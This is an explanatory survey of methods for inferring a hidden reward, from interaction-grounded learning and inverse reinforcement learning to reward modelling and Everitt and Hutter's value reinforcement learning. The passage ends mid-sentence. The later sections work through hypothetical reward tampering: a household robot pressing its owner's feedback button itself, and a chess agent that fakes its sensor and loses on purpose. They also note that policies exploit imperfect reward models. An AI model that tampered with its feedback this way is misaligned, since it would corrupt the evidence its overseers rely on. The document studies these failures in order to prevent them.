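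Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that every problem of this kind, not only those set in corridors, has a mirror image in which all the good actions are bad and all the signals have the opposite meaning. The learner observes exactly the same thing in both, so it needs something other than the signals to determine which one it is in.

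### Learning without a list of tasks

Unlike Grizou's method, *interaction-grounded learning* doesn't need a finite list of candidate tasks or a planner that can work out the correct action for each. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for problems with a single step. The learner observes a context x, takes an action a, and receives a *feedback vector* y, which is a list of numbers that might encode a sound recording or an image. The learner never sees the reward r, which is either 0 or 1.

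Suppose the robot picks up one of ten kinds of object and has ten places to put it. The object is the context and the place is the action. The hidden reward is 1 if the owner wants the object there, and the feedback vector is a recording of whatever she says next.

The learner trains two things together. One is a policy π, which chooses a place for each object. The other is a *decoder* ψ, which turns a feedback vector into a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the hidden reward. Maximising the average decoded reward doesn't work, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would give every policy a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing places at random:

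V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

A decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 0. To see what else this achieves, let V(π) be the share of objects that the policy really puts in the right place. If the owner's reaction depends only on whether the robot was right, the average decoded reward is

V(π, ψ) = V(π) × E[ψ(y) | r = 1] + (1 − V(π)) × E[ψ(y) | r = 0]

where E stands for the average. Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy leaves

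(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ, where Δψ = E[ψ(y) | r = 1] − E[ψ(y) | r = 0]

Δψ measures how well the decoder separates success from failure, and it doesn't depend on the policy. As long as Δψ is positive, the policy with the highest score also puts the most objects in the right place, even though the learner has never seen a reward.

### Why the three assumptions are needed

The method works only if the feedback carries information about the hidden reward. If the owner gives the same feedback whatever happens, Δψ is 0 for every decoder, so every policy gets the same score.

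It also needs the feedback to be independent of the context and the action once the reward is fixed. Otherwise it can fail, as in an example adapted from Xie and colleagues' 2022 paper. Objects and places are numbered from one to ten, and each object belongs in the place with its own number. After a mistake, the owner calls out the number of the place the robot used. After a success, she calls out the next number, with one following ten. A robot that sorts perfectly hears all ten numbers equally often, and so does a robot that acts at random, so perfect sorting scores 0 with any decoder. A robot that puts everything in place one hears "one" nine times in ten, so it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with a decoder that treats "one" as approval. The method would therefore train the robot to put everything in one place.

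Finally, random actions must rarely earn the reward, to break the sign symmetry. With ten places, a random robot is right one time in ten. Perfect sorting with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The mirror-image solution, which gets every object wrong and mistakes the owner's approval for disapproval and vice versa, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the robot can safely pick the higher score. With only two places, both solutions score 0.5, since (1 − 0.5) × 1 = (0 − 0.5) × (−1), and the robot has no reason to prefer either. In effect, the robot assumes that the reaction it gets most of the time while acting at random is disapproval.

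Xie and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called E2G. It starts with random actions, and must take enough of them to rule out the mirror-image solution. It then repeatedly takes a random action, refits the decoder and policy to all the random actions so far, and uses the policy for a growing number of steps. They prove that the gap between its average reward per step and that of the best policy shrinks towards zero.

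In a test of the approach, the learner had to name handwritten digits. After a correct answer it received a picture of a handwritten 1, and after a wrong answer a picture of a 0. It was not told which picture meant a correct answer. From 60,000 random guesses it learned to name 82.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for the same kind of learner with the true rewards and 90.6% for one that was given the right answers.

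That is a small loss for not knowing what the feedback means, but the test was easy, because a program that sorted the feedback pictures into two groups could also have solved it. Xie and colleagues use ten variants of the game to prove that sorting isn't enough in general. In variant seven, for example, a correct answer produces a picture of a 7 and a wrong answer produces any other digit at random. If the learner guesses at random, it sees all ten digits equally often in every variant, so it can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means success. Interaction-grounded learning can identify that digit because it also uses the contexts and actions. In variant seven, a good policy makes 7s appear every time, while no policy can make 3s appear more than one time in nine.

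### Feedback that depends on the action

People often react to what the robot did as well as to whether it was right. Brain signals are an extreme case, because they contain a response to whatever the person has just seen. The 2022 version allows the feedback to depend on the action in any way, as long as it doesn't depend on the context.

The learner now treats each action separately, for example by grouping all the occasions on which the robot put something in the sink. One function predicts the reward from the object, and another decodes it from the owner's reaction. The two are trained to agree when the object and reaction come from the same occasion, and to disagree when they come from different ones. Because the place is fixed, the only link between the object and the reaction is whether the object belonged there, so the two functions can succeed only by tracking the hidden reward.

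The two functions can still get the reward backwards, because they agree equally well if both swap 0 and 1. Choosing the right version requires knowing, for each action, whether some baseline policy is usually right or usually wrong when it takes that action. In the experiments, the baseline was random choice, which is usually wrong. If the decoder labels more than half of the random attempts as successes, the learner flips the decoder's output.

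Xie and colleagues tested this on 271 classification problems, with feedback that contained both the action and the reward. The 2021 method reached an average accuracy of 15.7%, which was worse than always giving the same answer (25.3%). The new method reached 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that saw the true rewards. On the 83 largest problems, it came much closer to that learner, at 50.1% against 58.4%. The new method needs a lot of data because it learns a separate decoder for each action, which would be a problem for a robot with hundreds of possible actions.

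They also simulated a person who imagines the digit 7, 8 or 9 while the program tries to guess it from brain scans. The feedback mixed the brain's response to seeing the guess with the person's judgement of whether it was right. The 2021 method stayed at about 33% accuracy, which is chance. The new one reached 89.1% with 1% noise and 64.3% with 10% noise. The simulator used data from real scans, but they have not yet shown that a live person's signals meet the assumptions.

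Some assumption about the feedback is always necessary. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, it can determine the reward perfectly and still give the learner no new information, because the learner already knew both.

### Feedback that depends on the person

Suppose the owner's partner also speaks to the robot, but uses "dak" for "wrong" and "lum" for "correct". The robot can tell who is speaking, so the speaker is part of the context, and the feedback now depends on the context. This violates the assumptions of both earlier versions.

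Recommender systems have the same problem, since people express approval in different ways. Two levels of reward may also not be enough for them. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) simulates users who can be pleased, displeased or indifferent. A learner that assumed only two levels swung between pleasing and displeasing them. One would expect this from a method that identifies approval by its rarity, because strong dislike is rare too. Allowing for three levels solved the problem, but each kind of feedback in the simulation came from only one level, which makes decoding much easier than it would be with real users.

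*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for personalised feedback. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to tasks with several steps, where the feedback arrives only at the end.

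In both, the learner acts at random, then trains a model to guess, from the context and the feedback, which action it took. In one of the 2026 experiments, the best of five actions succeeds 90% of the time and each of the others 10%. After a success, the probability that the learner took the best action is 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. After a failure, that probability is only 0.03, and each of the other four actions has a probability of 0.24. Feedback that makes one action much more likely than the rest therefore means success, whatever it sounds like. Because the learner does this separately for each context, one person can say "dak" where another says "lum" to mean the same thing.

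The simplest way to use these probabilities is to count the reward as 1 whenever an action's probability passes a threshold, but a tiny error in the probability can then turn a 0 into a 1. Zhang and colleagues replaced the threshold with a gradual slope, designed so that with accurate probabilities the estimate is never above the true reward and is exact for the best action. The learner may underestimate the reward for a mediocre action for a while, but this doesn't lead it to choose that action over the best one.

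The 2026 test used three-step episodes and two contexts, one of which reversed the feedback. After 40,000 episodes, the learner's average reward was close to 0.7, while the best possible policy earns 0.729. A second test used about 3,700 dialogues on booking restaurants and films. The learner had to ask a clarifying question and then make the booking. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1, but a language model wrote the incorrect options, which may have made them easier to spot than real mistakes.

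Tasks with several steps bring a new difficulty, because some situations are equally good or bad whatever the robot does next. If the robot has dropped the mug, its owner may react the same way wherever it puts the pieces. Her reaction then carries no information about which action the robot took, so the robot can't decode it or work out whether a broken mug is better or worse than a whole one in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues show that the designer has to supply the value of such situations. They suggest a default of 0 for obvious failures, such as a chatbot replying "I don't know". That is reasonable for a chatbot that is supposed to answer questions, but a designer who doesn't know the task may not know which situations count as failures.

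## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling

The owner can show the robot what she wants without sending numbers or calling out words. She can put a mug away herself while the robot watches, pick the better of two videos of the robot tidying up, or push its arm aside when it carries coffee over her laptop. Each is evidence about the same unknown reward function. How much the robot can learn depends on what evidence it observes and what it assumes about how the owner produced that evidence.

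### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit many kinds of feedback into one formula by treating each as a choice. The person picks one option, c*, from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into something the robot could do. If R is a candidate reward function, the probability of her choice is

P(c* | R, C) = exp(β·R(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β·R(ψ(c)))

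where the sum runs over all the options in C. R scores a whole course of action here, and if an option could lead to several, the formula uses their average score. β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she nearly always takes the best one. The formula is a likelihood, so the robot can use it in Bayes' rule as it did with the cups, and combine different kinds of feedback in the same way.

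For a comparison, C contains the two videos. For a demonstration, it contains everything the owner could have done with the mug. For a correction, it contains every push she could have given the arm, and ψ smoothly bends the planned path to pass through the point she pushed the arm to. If she switches the robot off, she has chosen stopping over letting it finish, so its plan was probably worse than standing still.

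With praise and punishment, it is less obvious what the options are. Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person had expected it to do:

P(+1 | R) = exp(β·R(done)) / (exp(β·R(done)) + exp(β·R(expected)))

Suppose again that a mug is worth 0 on the table, 0.6 beside the sink and 1 in the sink, and that β is 5. The robot puts the mug beside the sink. If the owner expected it to leave the mug on the table, she sends +1 with probability 0.95. If she expected it to put the mug in the sink, the probability is 0.12. This fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour.

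Under Everitt and Hutter's all-or-nothing likelihood, by contrast, a +1 would mean the same thing whatever the owner had expected.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the owner had. If the owner puts a mug in the sink because the dishwasher is running, a robot that thinks the dishwasher was available will conclude that she prefers the sink. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and others showing that being wrong about the options can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inference.

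### Inferring reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone whom the agent assumes to be pursuing it. A common assumption is that this person is *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β·Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with actions as the options. The inference requires a lot of computation because the robot has to work out the best plan under every candidate reward function before it can judge a single action.

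Inverse reinforcement learning lets the robot learn before it has acted, and the owner doesn't have to grade its mistakes. But she has to be able to do the task, and the robot needs an accurate model of how she acts. Skalse and Abate argue that no such model will ever be completely right, since a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future exponentially and are neutral about risk, but there is a lot of evidence against both assumptions.

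A demonstrator may also still be learning. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such a demonstrator on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's policy was fixed, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Modelling the demonstrator as a learner usually fixed this, even with the wrong learning parameters.

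A learner can even reveal more about its preferences than an expert. In another of Giles and Chan's examples, two actions each produce an apple or a banana at random. An expert has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices don't show which fruit it likes. A learner that gets an apple and then repeats the same action has shown that it likes apples.

Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility theorems about inferring a person's reward function and her way of acting together, as the robot might try to do with its owner. A learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have some useless explanations open to it. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward function acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative, which is the same sign symmetry as with "dak" and "lum".

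### Inferring reward from comparisons

In *reward modelling*, a model learns to predict people's judgements, and an agent then trains to score well on that model. The judgements are usually comparisons, and the usual assumption about them is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))))

Here x is the situation, such as a question to a chatbot, and y₁ and y₂ are two responses. This is the choice formula with two options and β set to 1. A response that scores 1 higher is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

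Developers commonly use reward modelling to train language models on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the final layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the next step, in which a second language model writes responses and is trained to raise the average number the first model gives them.

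The reward model fits the evidential reading because it uses human judgements to estimate something hidden. The model that writes the responses only maximises that estimate, and nothing in the procedure makes it allow for errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the true reward eventually falls if training optimises an imperfect substitute hard enough. The paper also gives a theoretical justification for combining several reward models to reduce this problem.

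*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make preference judgements under time pressure and may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

People also want different things. Suppose half of a group ranks the sink above the table and the table above the dishwasher, while the other half has the opposite ranking. Every comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, comparisons of two responses can't identify the mixture of preferences in a group, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model that pools everyone's choices can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each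 other. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a separate reward model for each person instead.

### What a number, a demonstration and a comparison rule out

Suppose the mug can end up on the table, in the sink or in the dishwasher, and the robot has five candidate reward functions. It gets three pieces of evidence: it receives +1 for putting the mug in the sink, it sees the owner put a mug in the dishwasher when all three places are free, and she says she prefers the sink to the table. Assume for now that the +1 equals the true reward and that the owner always chooses what she likes best.

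| Candidate | Table | Sink | Dishwasher | Fits the +1? | Fits the demonstration? | Fits the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| E | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | no |

Only A fits the number, the demonstration and the comparison. The number gave the sink's value but no information about the dishwasher's. The demonstration showed that the dishwasher ranks first but not how the other two places rank, and the comparison ranked only those two.

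C is A doubled, and D is A with 1 added to every value. Error-free choices between these places would be the same under all three, so demonstrations and comparisons of this kind don't determine the scale or the offset. One correct number is enough to identify the right candidate among these five.

An owner who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. With β at 1, she prefers the sink to the table 73% of the time under A and 88% of the time under C, so if the robot asks often enough, it can tell whether A or C is right. But it has to know β, because halving β and doubling every reward leaves all the probabilities the same.

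Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the robot has to do. If the dishwasher is free, the robot puts the mug there under A, C, D and E. If it is full, the robot leaves the mug on the table under E. If we subtract 1.5 per trip for battery use, the trip from the table to the sink is worthwhile under C but not under A. D gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, so it could give the robot a reason to put off finishing, like the dog that turned round at the door.

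Even a correct ranking may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the true values are 0 for the table, 0.9 for beside the sink and 1 for in the sink, and the robot has learned 0, 0.1 and 1, which are in the right order. The robot can put the mug beside the sink safely, or try for the sink with a 50% chance of leaving it on the table. Under the true values, the safe option is worth 0.9 and the gamble 0.5, but the robot values them at 0.1 and 0.5, so it chooses the gamble.

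### Formal limits on what evidence can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function different kinds of evidence can never detect, even with unlimited data. Their reward functions can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current one. One important change is *potential shaping*:

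R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose the robot carries the mug from the table to the counter and then to the sink, only the second step earns a reward of +1, and γ is 0.9. If Φ is 0.5 for the counter and 0 elsewhere, the steps earn 0.45 and 0.5 instead, but the discounted total is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Going back from the counter to the table earns −0.5, so going back and forth gains nothing.

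Boltzmann-rational demonstrations can't distinguish these two functions, and neither can an exact score for the whole evening, as long as Φ is 0 in the starting state. A correct number after each step would distinguish them, because when the mug reached the counter the owner would send 0 under one function and 0.45 under the other. Without those numbers, the robot can't tell whether she values having mugs on the counter for its own sake.

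The second change involves chance. Suppose the robot gets the mug to the sink nine times in ten and otherwise drops and breaks it. One reward function gives +1 for success and −1 for a breakage, which averages 0.8. Another gives 0 for success and +8 for a breakage, which also averages 0.8. The same behaviour is optimal under both, so demonstrations in this flat fit them equally well. In a flat where the robot drops half the mugs, the averages become 0 and 4, and the second function strongly encourages carrying mugs.

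Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome. Sending a number after each outcome would avoid the problem here, because a person would not send a high number, such as +8, for a bad outcome like a broken mug.

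How much comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on the errors people make. Error-free comparisons don't determine the reward's scale. If the errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and people can compare any two stretches of behaviour, including a single step against no steps, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step. Few real comparisons are this flexible. In language-model training, people compare responses to the same question, so adding a constant to all the scores for one question doesn't change the predicted preferences (*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition). Scores of 3 and 1 for one question predict the same 88% preference as scores of −5 and −7 for another, so we can't tell from the model's scores whether both answers to a question are bad.

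*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned values are comparable only between items linked by similar comparisons. If the owner has compared different places for the mug and different places for the newspaper, but never the mug with the newspaper, the robot can't tell which to deal with first.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) restores the missing level and scale by adding judgements of single responses. It models the quality of each response as a bell curve with an average and a spread. If 84% of people judge an answer to be above 0 and 50% judge it to be above 1, the curve must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. These judgements resemble the feedback from the owner's handset because they rate one thing at a time on a fixed scale.

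Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other does not. They found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so evidence from several environments may help more.

Numerical rewards do well in this comparison because the calculation assumes that they are correct. If the owner grades the robot against her expectations, a +1 means that it did better than she expected, so the robot no longer has a fixed scale. Demonstrations and comparisons can also give the robot information about states it isn't in, which is useful if the reward signal is corrupt in some states.

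### When the designer writes a reward function

The designer can also be the source of the evidence, as in the *inverse reward design* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their likelihood for the written function depends on how well it works in training:

P(R̃ | R, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under R, of the behaviour that R̃ produces in M̃)

R̃ is the reward function the designer wrote, R is a candidate for the true reward function, and M̃ is the training environment. In the choice formula, the options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and ψ gives the behaviour each would produce in training. Suppose the designer tested the household robot in a flat without a cat. A penalty for stepping on cats would have made no difference there, so leaving it out of the written function is no evidence that stepping on cats is fine.

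To test this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The designer prefers dirt and forgets that lava exists. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, whose weight had never mattered in training. In another version, two sensors had always given matching readings in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.

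The robot that inferred the designer's intentions entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward function as given. It also did better in a harder version where it had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could label lava as the target before reward inference began.

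The robot avoided the lava by choosing the route with the best result under the worst candidate in a sample from its posterior. Inference alone would not have been enough, because maximising the average reward over all the candidates is the same as using one averaged reward function, so the uncertainty has no effect. Comparing routes by their worst candidate required a common reference point, since the zero of each candidate was arbitrary. The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiment used a simulated designer and reward functions that add up weighted features, so it doesn't show how well the assumption describes real designers.

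### Demonstrations and words meant to teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is only trying to do the task. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a robot both try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person may therefore do something inefficient because it is informative. For example, the owner might put a mug in the sink but leave a newspaper on the table to show that she doesn't want the table bare. Like the learners that interpret praise as a message, the robot can draw the right conclusion only if it knows that she is teaching.

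Language can do this more directly. "I don't mind papers on the table" distinguishes "mug in the sink" from "bare table", which numerical feedback from a hundred ordinary evenings could not do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares *instructions*, which name an action, with *descriptions*, which give the value of a feature, using the example of learning to pick mushrooms. In simulations, instructions worked better when the learner had to make one choice under supervision, and descriptions worked better when it would later make many choices alone.

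People mix different forms of feedback. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), teachers sent free-form chat messages to a learner that was collecting coloured shapes of unknown value. The learner estimated how positive each message was and which features it referred to. It applied "good job" to whatever it had just collected, and "yellow is bad" to the colour.

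The best version also guessed what people left unsaid. It took a bare "pink circles" as approval and assumed that features nobody mentioned were unimportant. With live teachers it earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for a more literal version and 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their scores. However, the programmers had told it which words referred to which shapes and colours, information that a robot hearing only "dak" and "lum" doesn't have.

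### Learning the link between behaviour and reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula for human behaviour with examples. It trains a network on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of a state from a description of that state and a few recordings of someone's behaviour. Like Humplik and colleagues' belief network, this network learns from correct answers supplied during training. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predictions approach the average reward under the correct posterior.

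In one test, a simulated robot hand only reached towards the place where an object should go. The network inferred the reward from these gestures, and an agent trained on that reward scored 0.82, where 1 means the object is at the goal throughout. An agent with the true reward scored 0.90. Three methods that treated the gestures as attempts to do the task scored about 0.

The result shows that behaviour can reveal a goal without achieving it. However, scripts produced all the gestures, and training used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, though an easier task needed far less data. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that leaving out states the agent might later visit could produce a reward function the agent could exploit.

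Another way to supply the link is to borrow a model that already connects pictures with words. Rahman and Wachs (2026), in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version InfeRL. A person states a goal such as "keep the pole upright", and the agent's reward is the similarity between that sentence and the latest images:

r = α·cos(f(images), f(goal))

f turns images or text into lists of numbers, cos measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, and α sets the scale. An earlier abstract, *Intent‑Based Reward Inference for Value‑Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, reports results close to those of agents trained on the environment's own rewards. InfeRL doesn't infer an unstated task, however. The person gives the agent its goal, and the agent estimates how well it is doing.

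Rahman and Wachs checked whether these estimates rank the agent's attempts in the same order as the true rewards. For balancing a pole, the two rankings agreed on every pair, but they agreed just as well when the sentence described a pole that had fallen over. This is probably because balancing attempts end when the pole falls, so longer attempts collect more of either reward, regardless of the sentence. For a four-legged simulated robot moving at random, the rankings agreed on only about 30% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Rahman and Wachs also argue that if the ranking is right, any training step that raises the estimated reward raises the true one, but the gamble with the mug is a counterexample.

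Language models can also supply priors. In an example from *GIFT Test Time Reward Generalization from Human Intent*, a person packs paintbrushes, which could mean "pack art supplies" or "pack flat items". A language model infers the first meaning, so the robot packs modelling clay and leaves a toothbrush behind. This will work well for people with ordinary wishes, but badly for someone who does want the flat items packed.

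### What each method needs

If the designer doesn't know the tasks, the owner has to supply the missing information after the robot has left the factory, using numbers, demonstrations, comparisons or words. Inverse reward design needs a designer who knows enough about the task to write a reward function. Supervised reward inference needs examples of similar tasks with known rewards.

| Method | Data | Assumption about the source | Main ambiguity | Main failure | What the designer must supply |
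|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from received rewards | A number after each action | The number reports the true reward, perhaps with errors | The value of states without a number | Corrupt numbers, or a wrong idea of what the owner is grading | A prior over tasks and a likelihood for the numbers |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Someone's behaviour | The person acts almost optimally | Different reward functions that lead to the same behaviour | A wrong model of how the person acts | A model of behaviour and of the available options |
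| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour that may be meant to teach | The person knows the reward and wants the robot to earn it | Different goals that call for the same lesson | Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching, or the reverse | A model of how people teach |
| Reward modelling | Choices between two behaviours | People choose the better one more often as the gap grows | The zero level, and often the scale | The agent finds behaviour that the model overrates | Behaviours to compare and people to compare them |
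| Inverse reward design | A written reward function | It works well in the training environment | Anything that made no difference in training | Too much caution, or a true reward outside the candidates | The written function and a model of the training environment |
| Reward inference from language | Instructions, descriptions or comments | The speaker is trying to be helpful | Features the speaker doesn't mention | A wrong link between words and features | A way to connect words with actions and features |
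| Supervised reward inference | Any behaviour, including gestures | It resembles the behaviour in the training examples | Different goals that produce the same behaviour | People or states unlike those in the examples | Many examples of behaviour with known rewards |

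## Acting on the inferred task without distorting the evidence

A robot that learns its task while carrying it out can influence the evidence it learns from. Suppose the owner goes out after the first blue cup and leaves her handset on the table, next to ten red cups. When she was at home, moving one red cup and waiting for her answer was worth about 3.65.

But the robot could also move a red cup and press +1 itself. If it updates as though she had pressed the button, the probability of "cups" rises from 0.54 to 0.80, and each red cup seems to be worth 0.70, or about 7 for all ten. The robot knew which number it would receive before it pressed, so it learns nothing about what she wants. Yet this plan scores almost twice as high as the test in which she presses the button.

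The restriction in Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning removes this incentive by stopping the agent from choosing what it will learn.

### Two sets of beliefs

In this model, the agent takes one action a, reaches a state s and receives one reward. The state has two parts. The *inner state* covers the chess board and the rest of the world, and the *delusion function* d describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward. A person or program with the true utility function u\* assigns the state an *inner reward* ř = u\*(s), the state's true reward. The agent sees only the observed reward r = d(ř). If the sensor is intact, the two rewards are equal. If the agent has made the sensor always report 1, r is 1 whatever ř is.

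The agent has two sets of beliefs, B about events and C about the task. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C starts with a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions and uses the all-or-nothing likelihood C(r | s, u), which treats the observed reward as if it were always the inner reward. Averaging this likelihood over the prior gives C(r | s), the probability of each reward if the sensor is accurate.

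The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and candidates. The agent works out where the action would lead, which number it would see there, what it would then believe about the task, and how good the state would be according to those later beliefs.

This seems to give the agent a reason to care about the task, but it doesn't. For a given state and reward, Bayes' rule eliminates every candidate except those with u(s) = r. All the remaining candidates give the state a score of r, so their average is also r:

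Σ_u C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

The value formula then simplifies to V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, which is the expected observed reward, so the agent would choose the same actions as one that maximises the signal. The proof requires at least one candidate that assigns the reward r to the state, because otherwise C(r | s) is 0 and Bayes' rule divides by zero.

### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that can reach a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions, and the more probable one is true:

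| Candidate | Prior | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent can also set its sensor however it likes. If it goes to the neutral position and leaves the sensor alone, it observes 0, learns nothing and scores 0. If it loses and makes the sensor report 1, it is certain to observe 1. Only u₂ gives the lost position a 1, so the posterior is

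C(u₂ | lost, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The agent would then be certain that losing was the goal, so it scores this plan at u₂(lost) = 1. It therefore loses on purpose, even though it initially considers u₁ twice as likely as u₂.

An ordinary wireheading agent could set the sensor to 1 in either position, so it would have no reason to lose. This agent also needs a task for which 1 is the correct reading, and it finds one only in the lost position.

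### Restricting the agent's actions

The remedy is to compare the two sets of beliefs. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, in every state s it might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

B predicts the reward the agent will actually see, and C predicts the reward it would see from an intact sensor. If the agent loses and fakes a 1, B gives that reward a probability of 1 while C gives it only 1/3, so the action fails the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree whenever the sensor is intact, so actions that leave it intact always pass. The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest value.

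They prove that such an agent has no incentive to wirehead. For a permitted action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s) in the value formula, and it cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) × Σ_r C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the rewards add up to 1. What remains is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

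The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing that reward. It still learns from the reward when it arrives, but it can't choose actions in order to learn one thing rather than another.

In the chess example, the neutral position is still worth 0. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter add that two kinds of tampering would also pass the test in this example: fixing the sensor at 0, and making it swap +1 and −1. In the neutral position they are right, because every candidate gives a reward of 0 there and neither change affects it. In the lost position, both appear to fail the definition:

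| Lost position | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What C expects | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | |
| B with the sensor intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | yes |
| B with the sensor fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| B with +1 and −1 swapped | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | no |
| B with the sensor fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The test would allow the swap only if the two candidates were equally likely. The error matters because losing with a swapped sensor has an expected observed reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the test allowed the swap, the agent would prefer it to the neutral position and lose on purpose again. The error does not affect the theorem, which relies on the definition rather than the example.

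The toy experiment fits the definition too. Its 20 states combine five inner states with four sensor settings, which are intact, sign reversed, fixed at −3 and fixed at 3. It has seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent can go straight to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The test usually left the restricted agent only states with the sensor intact. It could usually rule out the reversed sign because the prior was not symmetric. The experiment confirms that the algebra works when the assumptions hold, but the programmers built those assumptions into the toy world.

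### What the designer has to supply

The main assumption is that B and C agree about honest states. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting with B, which any agent with a model of its environment already has, and calculating C from it. In a state where the sensor is definitely intact, every possible reward gives one equation:

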